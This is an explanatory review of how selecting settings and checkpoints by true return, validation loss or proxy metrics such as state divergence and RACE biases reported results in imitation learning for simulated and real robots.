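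A user who has demonstrations but no reward function, and who picks one of the 25 configurations at random, should expect a score of 50%. If a paper reports 63% and claims that its method needs only demonstrations, it wrongly credits the method with 13 points that came from using the true reward to pick the best configuration. Running more new episodes doesn't correct this error.

Picking the best of many runs can also skew comparisons between methods. Suppose a researcher compares her method with an older one that is equally good, but tries 25 configurations of hers and only 5 of the older one. When she tests the best configuration of each on new episodes, her method will score about 63% and the older one about 58%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends at least giving every method the same number of configurations. This would make the comparison fairer, but both scores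 would still include an improvement that came from using the true reward to choose a configuration.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* argues that training several policies and keeping the best is a different algorithm from training one, in reply to the defence that practitioners also do this. If $A$ is the original method, then training $N$ policies and keeping the best is $A^N$, and a researcher who wants to report on $A^N$ should repeat the whole procedure several times. In reward learning, the two also need different inputs, since $A$ learns only from demonstrations and $A^{25}$ in the example also uses 500 episodes scored with the true reward. $A^{25}$ may be sensible for someone who can score 500 episodes, but *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that trying many settings is not possible in most real deployments. Even a handful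 may be unrealistic in a system that cools a data centre.

Without the reward, a user can still do better than a random pick if she has a useful proxy metric. If the proxy and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $r$, choosing the policy with the best proxy score gives an expected quality of

$$\mu + m_N\,r\,s_c.$$

Measured success over 20 episodes has a correlation of 0.67, which again gives the 13-point gain. A proxy with a correlation of 0.3 would gain her about 6 points, and one with a negative correlation would be worse than choosing at random.

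## How far do imitation-learning scores fall when the true return may not choose the settings?

The drop ranges from almost nothing to most of the score, depending on the method and on what replaces the true return. Hussenot and colleagues at Google Research measured it by training more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks and choosing among them with and without the true return. Their best proxy metric compares the states a robot visits with the states in the demonstrations. When they used this metric to choose both the imitation method and its settings, the selected policies earned about as much as the demonstrator. For any single method, however, selecting by proxy gave much worse results than selecting by the true return on the four robot-hand tasks.

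### 100 simulated practitioners

Five of the nine tasks come from Gym and involve moving a body forward: Humanoid, Walker2d (the Gym version of Walker), the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The other four, from a set called Adroit, use a five-fingered hand that must open a door, hammer in a nail, turn a pen to a given angle, or carry an object to a given place ("relocate"). All demonstrations came from programs trained by reinforcement learning. Each method could learn from 11 demonstrations on a Gym task and 20 on an Adroit task, and the team held back five more for checking.

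The methods were behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL). PWIL also lets the robot practise, but it has no discriminator and rewards the robot for keeping its states and actions close to the demonstrator's.

For each pair of method and task, the team drew 100 random configurations under each of five seeds and trained a policy with each one, for 500 policies per pair and 13,500 in all. They evaluated every policy at 20 points during training, usually over 50 episodes each time, or half a million episodes per pair.

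They then used these policies to simulate practitioners running sweeps. Each practitioner gets a random 25 of the 100 configurations, picks one of the 25 final policies using a given selection signal, and is scored by that policy's true return. Twenty draws for each of the five seeds give 100 practitioners. In a second version, each practitioner can pick any of the 20 checkpoints from each run, and so chooses among 500 policies.

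Scores are scaled so that a random policy's return is 0 and the demonstrator's average return is 1. Hussenot and colleagues do not describe running new test episodes after choosing the settings, so the scores of settings chosen on the true return may reflect some luck as well as real improvement.

### Four signals that need no reward

*Action error* is the simplest proxy. It takes the $n$ states $s_i$ in the demonstrations and compares the action the policy would choose with the action $a_i$ the demonstrator took:

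$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i\rVert^2$$

This is the prediction error that Ho and Ermon used to decide when to stop behavioral cloning. It can be computed without running the policy, which is convenient, but it therefore cannot show whether small errors add up and cause a fall.

*State divergence* does require running the policy. It collects the states $x_i$ that the robot visits and measures their Wasserstein distance from the states $y_j$ in the demonstrations. This distance is the least average movement that would turn one set of states into the other:

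$$W = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert$$

The numbers $T_{ij}$ specify how shares of the robot's time are matched with shares of the demonstrator's, so that every moment of both is used exactly once. Suppose torso height were the only coordinate and the demonstrator kept its torso at 1.4 metres throughout. A robot that spent half its time at 1.4 metres and half lying down at 0.4 metres would have a state divergence of half a metre. The actual calculation uses all coordinates, rescaled so that each varies equally, and a faster approximation of the minimum. Even with the approximation, the calculation was slow enough that the team used 10 episodes per policy instead of 50.

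*Random network distillation* measures how familiar the robot's states are. One neural network $f$ has random weights that never change, and a second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce its outputs on the demonstrated states. On unfamiliar states, $\hat f$ has had no practice and tends to be wrong. The score for a state $s$ is

$$\exp\bigl(-\lVert f(s) - \hat f(s)\rVert\bigr),$$

which is close to 1 when the state resembles the demonstrations. A robot could get a high score by holding a single familiar posture for the whole episode. State divergence would penalise it for all the demonstrated states it never reached.

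The last proxy is the *imitation return*, the sum of the learned reward over an episode. Cloning has no learned reward, so this proxy applies only to the other two methods.

### What the proxies recovered

When Hussenot and colleagues used the true return to choose both configuration and checkpoint, all three methods matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. Cloning clearly beat its demonstrator at turning the pen. They argue that an imitator should not outperform its demonstrator, because it only tries to copy, and they call the result an artifact of selection. Among 500 imperfect copies, some will happen to earn more than the demonstrator, and selecting on the true return picks them out. A clone might also beat its demonstrator by averaging out the demonstrator's random slips, but a practitioner with only demonstrations has no reason to look for a policy that scores above them.

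Cloning also looks stronger here than in Ho and Ermon's experiments because it learned from complete demonstrations. Ho and Ermon, like many later researchers, kept only a fraction of the state-action pairs, which makes the task harder for cloning. Hussenot and colleagues saw little practical reason for discarding data, since someone who has recorded a demonstration would normally use all of it.

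State divergence was the best proxy for every method. When the team used it to choose both the method and the settings, the average return was similar to the demonstrator's on both sets of tasks. But on Adroit, each individual method scored far lower when tuned with the proxies than when tuned on the true return. The team concluded that selecting on the return can lead researchers to overestimate a method considerably.

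Both results can be true because the methods fail on different tasks. On the door task, cloning scored between 1.00 and 1.05 with settings chosen on any of the nine tasks. PWIL scored 1.01 with settings chosen on the door task itself, but only 0.03 with settings chosen on Hopper. A practitioner who can switch to cloning doesn't need good settings for PWIL. The state divergence result therefore supports the claim that imitation can work without a true reward if the user tries several methods. It offers less support to a paper about one new method, because its readers want to know how well that method would work for them.

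Policies selected by action error reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's return for some pairs of method and task. Action error was a poor way to choose between methods, however, because cloning minimises it during training, so clones had the lowest error even where they were clearly not the best policies available. Selecting by random network distillation worked well on Gym, though less well than state divergence. It did poorly on Adroit, which the team suspected was due to Adroit's more varied starting positions.

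It made little difference whether the metrics used the training demonstrations or the five held-out ones. This suggests that a practitioner can train on all the demonstrations, which is useful when they are hard to collect.

Early stopping by state divergence almost always raised the score, unless the final policy had already nearly solved the task. PWIL gained most from it on Adroit. If the metric used to pick a checkpoint is poor, keeping the final policy may work better.

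### Why the learned reward picks badly

Choosing settings by imitation return, which the policy trains to maximise, usually worked worse than choosing them by action error, though PWIL on Gym was an exception. For adversarial imitation, Hussenot and colleagues explain that the learned reward keeps changing, so returns from different runs or different moments are not comparable.

Choosing settings by the imitation return can favor a much worse robot, because each run's return depends on its own discriminator. In Ho and Ermon's version, the reward for each step is $-\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from the robot. Suppose that in one run the robot falls over at once, but the discriminator learns so slowly that it still gives $D = 0.5$ for everything. The robot collects 0.69 per step. In another run, the robot walks very well but swings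 its arms slightly too far, and a sharp discriminator detects this and gives $D = 0.9$. That robot collects 0.11 per step. Over 1,000 steps the imitation returns are 693 and 105, so a practitioner who picked the run with the higher return would choose the robot that fell over.

The sweep also included three formulas for turning $D$ into a reward:

$$-\log D, \qquad \log(1-D), \qquad \log(1-D) - \log D.$$

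If a robot imitates so well that even the best discriminator outputs $D = 0.5$, the three reward formulas give it 0.69, −0.69 and 0 per step. Three equally perfect imitators, each scored with a different formula, would have imitation returns of 693, −693 and 0 over 1,000 steps, so choosing the highest return would select a formula regardless of how the robot walks.

PWIL's imitation return also worked poorly for choosing settings on Adroit, even though PWIL has no discriminator to cause the problem. Its reward comes from an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, and the researchers suspected that this bound was too loose on Adroit. Settings chosen by state divergence, which computes the distance itself, were better.

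### Borrowing settings from another robot

A practitioner can also copy settings from a similar task that has a reward. Hussenot and colleagues tested this by choosing the configuration with the highest true return on one task and using it on another. The table gives the scores on Humanoid. Every row uses the checkpoint selected by state divergence, so the true return affected only the settings.

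| Settings chosen on | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Walker2d | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Ant | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Hopper | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

Adversarial imitation trained on Humanoid demonstrations beats the demonstrator when its settings are chosen on Humanoid itself. Its score falls to less than a third of the way from a random policy's to the demonstrator's when it uses the best settings for Walker2d, the most similar robot, and it is barely better than random with the best settings for Hopper.

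The choice of settings reverses the ranking of two methods. A paper that tuned on Humanoid would report a score of 1.10 for adversarial imitation and 0.65 for cloning. Averaged over the four borrowed settings, cloning scores 0.47 and adversarial imitation about 0.2. A user who copied settings from another walking robot would probably do better with cloning.

Part of the drop may come from chance in training. The score of 1.10 is from the run that won the selection, so it includes any luck that run had with its starting weights. A configuration selected on another robot has to be retrained on Humanoid, so it loses any such luck. The team lists this randomness as one of two possible causes of poor transfer. The other is that different robots need different settings. Retraining the winning Humanoid configuration on new seeds would separate the two causes.

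Settings transferred better to easy tasks than to hard ones. With Humanoid's settings, adversarial imitation scored 0.91 on Hopper, while Hopper's settings gave 0.06 on Humanoid. The choice of settings mattered least on HalfCheetah, where adversarial imitation scored between 0.83 and 1.06 whichever of the nine tasks supplied them. A researcher who tested adversarial imitation only on HalfCheetah would conclude that the algorithm's settings hardly matter. Settings chosen on a hard task don't always transfer well either, since Humanoid's gave only 0.23 on Ant.

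Cloning, a simpler method with fewer settings, transferred best overall. In the paper's table, its settings transferred very well from the walking robots to the hand tasks and poorly in the other direction. Settings chosen on Ant scored 1.01 on the door task and 1.14 on hammering, whereas settings chosen on the door task scored 0.43 on Ant and 0.15 on HalfCheetah. The paper's text has the two directions reversed, probably by mistake.

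Each additional task used to choose the settings raised the average score. Even so, settings chosen on all the other tasks in the same set did worse than settings chosen by state divergence from a sweep on the new task. Borrowing settings from other tasks does avoid that sweep, an advantage that may matter more on a physical robot.

### Where state divergence can mislead

The nine tasks suit state divergence unusually well because the simulator supplies an exact and complete list of joint angles, positions and speeds, and the distance between two such lists reflects how much the states differ. Distance between camera images is a poorer measure, since a change in the light can alter most of the pixels. Hussenot and colleagues point out that a practitioner could first convert images into shorter lists of features, but choosing how to do that adds a setting to tune.

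Even with exact states, straight-line distance doesn't account for how the robot can move. Two postures may have similar state values even though the robot would have to get up from the floor to go from one to the other. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) instead learns a distance that accounts for the robot's dynamics, and reports better imitation from a single demonstration than with older distances. It uses this distance for training, so its results don't show whether the distance would also choose better configurations.

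The demonstrators were also close to optimal, so matching them and earning a high return were nearly the same goal. If the demonstrator performs poorly, the policy with the lowest state divergence will perform poorly in the same way. Hussenot and colleagues list imperfect demonstrations, incomplete observations and camera images as open problems.

The team used the true return to check the proxies themselves. They ranked policies by each metric and compared the order with the ranking by true return. They also tested how well each metric separated policies that earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's return from those that earned less. State divergence did best on both tests. Someone with a new task and no reward cannot repeat these tests, so they have to trust that a metric chosen on nine tasks will work on theirs. Reusing a metric is less of a concern than reusing a learning rate, because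 a measure of similarity to the demonstrations should depend less on the particular robot.

There is some theory to support choosing by demonstrations alone. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, prove a guarantee for a procedure that picks one policy from a finite set $\Pi$ by comparing each candidate's states and actions with the demonstrator's. The value lost relative to the demonstrator is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

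$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\,3\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{E}\rVert_1 + \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)\right].$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{E}$ describe how much time the policy and the demonstrator spend on each state-action pair, $N$ is the number of demonstrated pairs, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The reward per step is between 0 and 1, so the factor in front of the bracket is the highest possible total reward. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and minor factors.

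The second term depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as a sweep gets larger. Going from 25 candidates to 500 raises the logarithm from 3.2 to 6.2, and more demonstrations can offset the increase. The first term can leave the guarantee weak. If the best candidate differs from the demonstrator during a tenth of its time, the distance is 0.2 and the guarantee allows a loss of 60% of the highest possible total. The procedure also requires knowing exactly how every candidate would behave, which a practitioner could only estimate from rollouts.

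That first term becomes large when the robot is physically unable to do what the demonstrator did. In one experiment by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, a four-legged robot has to cross a small maze. The demonstrator took the upper corridor, but a block closes it to the learner, which must take the lower one to reach the goal. State divergence would penalize the learner for taking the lower corridor, since no demonstration goes there. The team dealt with a similar problem in training by showing the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position. To do this, they had to know that crossing the maze mattered and the route did not, which is the kind of knowledge a reward function normally supplies.

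### 500,000 agents ranked by the true return

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a second large study from the same group, took the usual approach and judged everything by the true return. It examined which of more than 50 design choices lead to good policies. The ten tasks were the five Gym robots, three of the Adroit tasks with demonstrations from a trained program, and the door and hammer tasks again with human demonstrations. The researchers first varied 57 settings at random across more than 120,000 agents, dropped the clearly poor options, and then varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents. Further experiments brought the total above 500,000 agents.

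They measured each agent's true return ten times during training and averaged the results, which favours configurations that learn quickly. To compare two options for one setting, they took the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations that used each option. A researcher who tries 13 random configurations has about an even chance of reaching that level, because the chance that all 13 fall short is $0.95^{13}$, or about 0.51. The comparison therefore identifies the best option for someone who can tune everything else by the true return and try roughly 13 configurations. A practitioner without the true reward might prefer an option with a higher typical score, even if its best scores are lower.

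Rescaling the robot's observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It could raise or lower the score depending on the task, so no single default is safe for a practitioner who can't tune on the true return. The best learning rate for a discriminator without special safeguards was roughly 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. On the four easiest Gym robots, however, the agents did very well without any of the usual *regularisers*, which stop the discriminator from becoming too exact, so a user could leave out that group of settings on those tasks.

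Orsini and colleagues also found that a configuration can score well without imitating much. The reward formula $-\log D$ is always positive, so the robot gains from every additional step. On tasks where falling ends the episode, this alone teaches it to stay up. The formula did much better than the others on such tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the team added *absorbing states*, which let the discriminator also judge the time after a fall. Someone selecting on the true return would have kept the formula for its high score and credited the demonstrations with behavior the robot learned because falling ended the episode.

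### Human demonstrations change the best settings

Some of the choices that worked best with demonstrations from a program did not work best with demonstrations from people. With a program as demonstrator, the best reward formula was $\log(1-D) - \log D$, and showing the discriminator both states and actions usually helped. With people, $-\log D$ worked better, and so did hiding the actions from the discriminator. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation, which suggests that the discriminator picks up people's quirks more easily than a program's.

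Orsini and colleagues suggest why this happens. People pause to think, and they stopped recording when they judged the task complete, so their demonstrations vary in length. The robot's episodes always last 200 steps, and the robot may be unable to match the human pattern exactly. The difference formula corresponds to a measure of mismatch with no upper limit, so visiting one state that the demonstrator never visits can bring an infinite penalty. The measure behind $-\log D$ has an upper limit, which probably makes it more tolerant when an exact match is impossible.

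The true return is also a less suitable measure of imitation when the demonstrations come from humans. In the door task, the environment's reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person may stop slightly earlier and consider the task done. Some of the human hammering demonstrations earned low returns, and the team suspected that these were failed attempts. The team still considered the environment's reward a reasonable measure of quality, but selecting on it favours policies that open the door fully over policies that copy the demonstrations.

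The team acknowledges that this evidence comes from only two tasks. It is still enough to cast doubt on default settings from studies with artificial demonstrators, including the one by Hussenot and colleagues, which used no human demonstrations. Neither study tested whether choosing settings by state divergence works well when the demonstrator pauses and hesitates.

### What newer work adds

No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison with current methods. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, come closest to extending it, because they used a proxy to choose part of the algorithm itself. They had a language model write new formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, trained a policy with each, and kept the formulas whose policies had the smallest Wasserstein distance from the demonstrations,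 which is essentially selection by state divergence.

The search tried 200 formulas on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders. The winning formula reduced the distance by 20% compared with Ho and Ermon's, the best existing formula, and increased the true return by 12.5%. It also did better on average than the older formulas on other games and simulated robots not used in the search. A second, independent search produced formulas of much the same shape. Selecting by a proxy therefore led to a real improvement in a fairly large search, but without a parallel search using the true return, we can't tell how much larger the improvement could have been.

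The true return still indirectly influenced some of these tests. Chirra and colleagues compared the new formula with Ho and Ermon's under five regularisation schemes, using settings from Orsini and colleagues, who had ranked their options by the true return. The new formula scored higher under three schemes and lower under two. It scored 0.80 against 0.32 with one scheme and 0.61 against 0.73 with another, so which formula does better depends on the scheme chosen.

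*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), which tested several methods on a task for two robot arms, still selected on the true return. Its search evaluated each configuration ten times during training, over ten episodes each time, and scored it by the highest of the ten average rewards. The configuration with the highest score was kept. This procedure uses the true reward to choose both settings and checkpoints, and it favours configurations that got one lucky set of ten episodes. For the methods that build on cloning, other configurations did about as well as the selected one, which fits the earlier finding that cloning is less sensitive to its settings.

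Unequal tuning also complicates comparisons between newer methods that learn from recorded data. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) points out that CLUE, a competing method with the highest total score in the paper's comparison, used whichever value of one constant worked best on each dataset. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) lists its own settings for 18 datasets. On the relocate task, one setting is 30 when part of the data comes from a cloned policy and 3 when it comes from people. A user with a third kind of data for the same task would not know which value to copy.

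Newer methods can be as sensitive to their settings as older ones. *RIZE* (2025) adjusts its target rewards automatically during training, but it still needs a starting value and a learning rate for each. In tests on Ant, setting the learning rate too high for one of the two targets made training unstable, and a poor starting value for the same target slowed or prevented learning. The other target tolerated a wide range of values.

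## Can a robot policy's best checkpoint be found without running it?

Recorded demonstrations can help narrow a list of checkpoints, but no metric computed from them has yet reliably identified the best one. State divergence, the best proxy in the study by Hussenot and colleagues, requires running every candidate, which accounts for most of the effort of evaluation on a physical arm. Feeding recorded observations to each checkpoint, comparing its predicted actions with the demonstrator's, and running only the closest match on the robot would take much less effort.

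### 2.7% instead of 80.7%

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that choosing a checkpoint without running the policy can go very badly. Their study, usually called robomimic after its software, compared six learning methods on five simulated and three real tasks. In simulation, they tested most policies every 50 epochs over 2,000 epochs of training, with 50 rollouts per test. Each training run therefore had 40 tests and 2,000 scored episodes, and they reported the highest of the 40 success rates.

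They also looked at which checkpoint they would have kept if they had chosen by *validation loss* instead of those rollouts. Validation loss is the quantity that training minimises, computed on demonstrations held out from training. The policy was a cloning network with a memory of recent observations. In one test, they held out 30% of the demonstrations for Square, where an arm puts a square nut on a rod, and for Transport, where one arm hands a hammer to another.

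| Task | Best checkpoint | Checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Transport | 64.0% | 0.7% |

Luck in the test episodes explains little of this gap. If all 40 checkpoints had a true success rate of 75%, the best of them would score about 87% on 50 rollouts, a gain of 12 points compared with the observed gap of 78. The gap arose mainly because validation loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300, when the policy could barely do the task, and success often kept rising long after the loss had started to rise.

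Holding out only 10% of the data also led to poor choices. Across the datasets, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the last checkpoint both did worse than the best one, by 10% to 100% of its success rate. Testing every checkpoint on the real arm was impractical, so Mandlekar and colleagues reported the last one over 30 rollouts. It put a can in a bin 73.3% of the time, whereas the best checkpoint in simulation succeeded 98.0% of the time from camera images. The real task may be harder, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from checkpoint selection.

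A paper that reports the maximum over checkpoints can also report the average over the last several. The average involves no choice of checkpoint, so readers can use the gap between the two numbers to roughly estimate how much selection raised the maximum.

### Why a low average error can hide a failure

Comparing a cloned policy's predictions with recorded demonstrations cannot show how its errors compound, because the policy is always given the next recorded observation, even if the action it predicted would have sent the robot somewhere else.

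Averaging causes a separate problem. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, a proposal for a better metric, illustrate it with two policies that have to move past a cup. Suppose that over 100 steps, policy A is 1 mm off at 99 steps and 30 mm off at one, where it breaks the cup. Policy B is 6 mm off at every step and gets to the destination. Their mean squared errors are

$$A:\ \frac{99\times 1^2 + 30^2}{100} \approx 10, \qquad B:\ 6^2 = 36,$$

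so selecting by average error picks the policy that breaks the cup.

Validation loss may also measure something other than the robot's actions. The robomimic network predicts several possible actions with a spread around each, and its loss presumably depends on the spread, but the team replaced the learned spread with a tiny fixed value during rollouts. If the network becomes overconfident, its loss can therefore rise while its predicted actions improve, which may partly explain why loss and success rose together.

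The mismatch is larger for policies that generate actions by removing noise. Diffusion Policy, a widely used method from 2023, starts from random numbers and corrects them in many small steps until they form a sequence of actions. Its loss measures how well the network removes noise added to demonstrations, averaged over light and heavy noise, but the robot executes only the final result of all the steps.

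### 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared metrics with real success on a cheap arm that had to pick up a green ball between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Two were the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a cloning method that predicts 100 actions at a time, and Diffusion Policy. The other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, are vision-language-action models, which developers pretrain on broad data and users then fine-tune for their own task. He ran 82 trained policies on the arm for 930 rollouts in total and computed each policy's action error on 25 held-out demonstrations.

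Policies with lower action error succeeded more often. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success, so the two would be correlated even if error didn't predict success among policies trained on the same number of demonstrations. To test whether this explained the correlation, Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on the number of demonstrations and compared the resulting correlations with the real ones. In the table, a negative correlation means lower error goes with higher success.

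| Policy | Actual correlation | Expected from the amount of data alone | Among policies with equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle starts removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Action error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations, which a user already knows. None of the correlations in the last column differs reliably from zero. However, most policies had only ten rollouts, which leaves each success rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so the study could have missed a weak relation.

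Action error was misleading for comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the lower a policy's error, the less often it succeeded, and the version with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This is partly because Cowling measured ACT's error over 100 future steps and Diffusion Policy's over 24, and distant steps are harder to predict.

That version was Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings, and in 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its starting position. Demonstrators had often waited a moment before moving, so a policy that never moves outputs the correct action in the first frames of many recordings. The held-out data contain no example of an arm that stays still for too long, because the demonstrator always moved in the end. When Cowling cut the idle starts from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, although the validation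 scores got slightly worse. The room was also darker than during recording, which explains some of the failures to start. Held-out data from the same sessions cannot reveal this problem either.

Action error may predict success better among rollouts in which the arm starts moving. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ had almost the same error, 4.98 and 5.11, measured over the same number of steps. Their overall success rates were 38% and 73%, but among rollouts in which the arm started, the rates were 71% and 73%. For SmolVLA, the correlation between error and success in started rollouts was −0.81, but the policies compared were trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may again explain much of the correlation.

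Cowling ran only the last checkpoint of each training run on the arm, so his rollouts do not test the choice between checkpoints of one run. He also computed validation loss and action error for 700 intermediate checkpoints. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose to between two and five times its starting value. With 200 demonstrations, action error fell by up to 29% over the same period. Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training, which is sensible given these curves, but he has no robot results to confirm it.

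### A chess king and a policy that never succeeds

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tested checkpoints from the same run. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to move a chess king between two named squares, and ran each model through 1,000 simulated trials. With 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but no model in the study succeeded in any trial before about 4,000. Selecting by validation loss would therefore have returned a policy with a success rate of zero. A later checkpoint would have been only slightly better, since the same run reached only 10% success after 165,000 updates.

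Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest action error would have worked better. The error fell throughout training, so the last checkpoint had the lowest, and longer training never noticeably lowered success in the finished models. But action error didn't help in comparing runs. After about 79,000 updates, it was 22 to 24 mm whether the model had learned from 100 demonstrations or 10,000, while success ranged from 8% to 48%.

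The choice of which checkpoints to save can matter more than the metric used to compare them. Kripner and Straka trained with a constant learning rate and then, in a copy of the run, lowered the rate to zero over the last tenth of the updates. With 10,000 demonstrations, this cool-down raised success from 29% to 60%. A user who saves checkpoints only at the constant rate cannot select the 60% policy, even with a perfect metric.

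### A selection rule that changes which method wins

The choice of metric can also distort a comparison between two methods. ACT uses an extra network, the encoder, only during training. The encoder compresses each demonstrated action sequence into a short code meant to capture differences in style between demonstrations. In ACT's original ablation, removing the encoder reduced average success on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%.

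Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, repeated the ablation in the original code, which keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. He also scored the final checkpoints of the same runs. These are the success rates for handing a cube from one gripper to the other, averaged over three training runs:

| Training steps | Checkpoint | With encoder | Without encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
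| 100,000 | Final | 78.8% | 74.5% |
| 100,000 | Lowest validation loss | 70.4% | 74.5% |
| 10,000 | Final | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 10,000 | Lowest validation loss | 38.3% | 61.1% |

After 100,000 steps, the version with the encoder was 4.4 points ahead at the final checkpoint and 4.1 points behind after selection. With three runs, the uncertainty on the 4.4 points is about 21 points in either direction, so neither difference is enough to tell which version is better. But selection lowered the score of the version with the encoder by 8 points in the longer runs and 20 in the shorter ones, while barely lowering the other version's score.

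A likely reason is that the two versions have different validation losses. With the encoder, the loss includes both the action error and a penalty on the amount of information in the code, so the same rule can stop the two versions at different stages of training. The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In Kang's own smaller implementation, with six runs, selection increased the encoder's lead from 6.2 points to 10.4. None of his tests reproduced the published drop to 2%, and the cause of that drop remains unknown.

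Selecting checkpoints by validation loss instead of true success can therefore make a comparison unfair in a different way. Keeping the final checkpoint of every run avoids this because it requires no metric or rollouts. The final checkpoint also beat the one with the lowest validation loss in the chess study's run with 100 demonstrations and, on average, in almost all of Kang's comparisons. In robomimic it did much worse than the best checkpoint, but part of that gap is luck, because the best checkpoint's score is the maximum over 40 tests.

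### How RACE scores a checkpoint

Averaged error penalises harmless deviations and gives full weight to predictions made after a serious mistake. Kim and colleagues designed RACE to fix both faults. It requires held-out recordings in which the task succeeded. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions from each recorded observation, without moving the robot.

RACE first measures how far the prediction is from the recorded actions, separately for quantities with different units, such as a hand's movement in millimetres and its rotation in degrees. Within the sequence, it averages only the larger half of the deviations, so that a brief large deviation still counts.

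It then sets a threshold $\eta$ for how large a deviation is acceptable at that moment. It finds the most similar observations in the recordings, using camera features and joint positions, and measures how much the recorded actions differ from each other. The threshold is a chosen quantile of these differences, so it is strict where demonstrators all did nearly the same thing, as when fitting a lid on a box, and loose where they moved freely through the air.

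A deviation $\delta$ gets the score

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\eta}-1,\ 0\right)\right).$$

If the threshold is 10 mm, any deviation up to 10 mm scores 1, so a policy doesn't score higher by imitating more closely than that. A deviation of 20 mm scores 0.37, and one of 30 mm scores 0.14.

With $G$ quantities, RACE combines their scores into one score for the step:

$$p_t = -\log\!\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{-w_g}\right).$$

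This gives low scores slightly more weight than an ordinary average would. If movement scores 1 and rotation 0.37, the result is 0.63, compared with an average of 0.68.

The scores of successive steps are then multiplied together, and the checkpoint's final score is the average of this running product over the recording, and then over all recordings:

$$C_t = p_1\,p_2\cdots p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t.$$

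Suppose a policy scores 0.37 on one step of a 100-step recording and stays within the threshold on every other step. If the mistake comes at step 20, the running product of the step scores stays at 0.37 from there to the end, and the policy's overall score is 0.49. If the mistake comes at step 90, the overall score is 0.93. An ordinary average of the step scores would be 0.99 in both cases.

The product also makes RACE sensitive to the thresholds. A policy whose deviations exceed the threshold by only 2% at every step scores 0.98 per step, but its final score over 100 steps is 0.43. That is lower than the score for the policy with one serious early mistake, although the extra 2% probably makes no difference to the task. The thresholds depend on the quantile and the number of similar observations, which somebody has to choose.

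### What RACE found on 12 checkpoints per run

Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained ten policies per task, saved 12 checkpoints from each run, and measured every checkpoint's success over 200 rollouts, for a total of 192,000 rollouts. They checked the metrics against these rollouts. Each metric used only the same ten held-out demonstrations.

One of the competing metrics was *off-manifold norm*, another recent proposal. It measures the part of the predicted action that no weighted combination of the demonstrator's actions in similar states can produce. The value is high when a policy moves in a direction no demonstrator used, but it can be zero when the policy moves much too far in the usual direction.

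The table gives the regret of choosing the checkpoint that each metric ranks highest, as a share of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints. If the best checkpoint succeeds 80% of the time and the worst 30%, a regret of 0.08 means the chosen checkpoint succeeds 76% of the time.

| Metric | Picks the best checkpoint | Best is among its top three | Rank correlation with success | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
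| RACE | 44% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Off-manifold norm | 25% | 54% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Validation loss | 31% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Action error (mean squared) | 0% | 8% | −0.22 | 0.50 |

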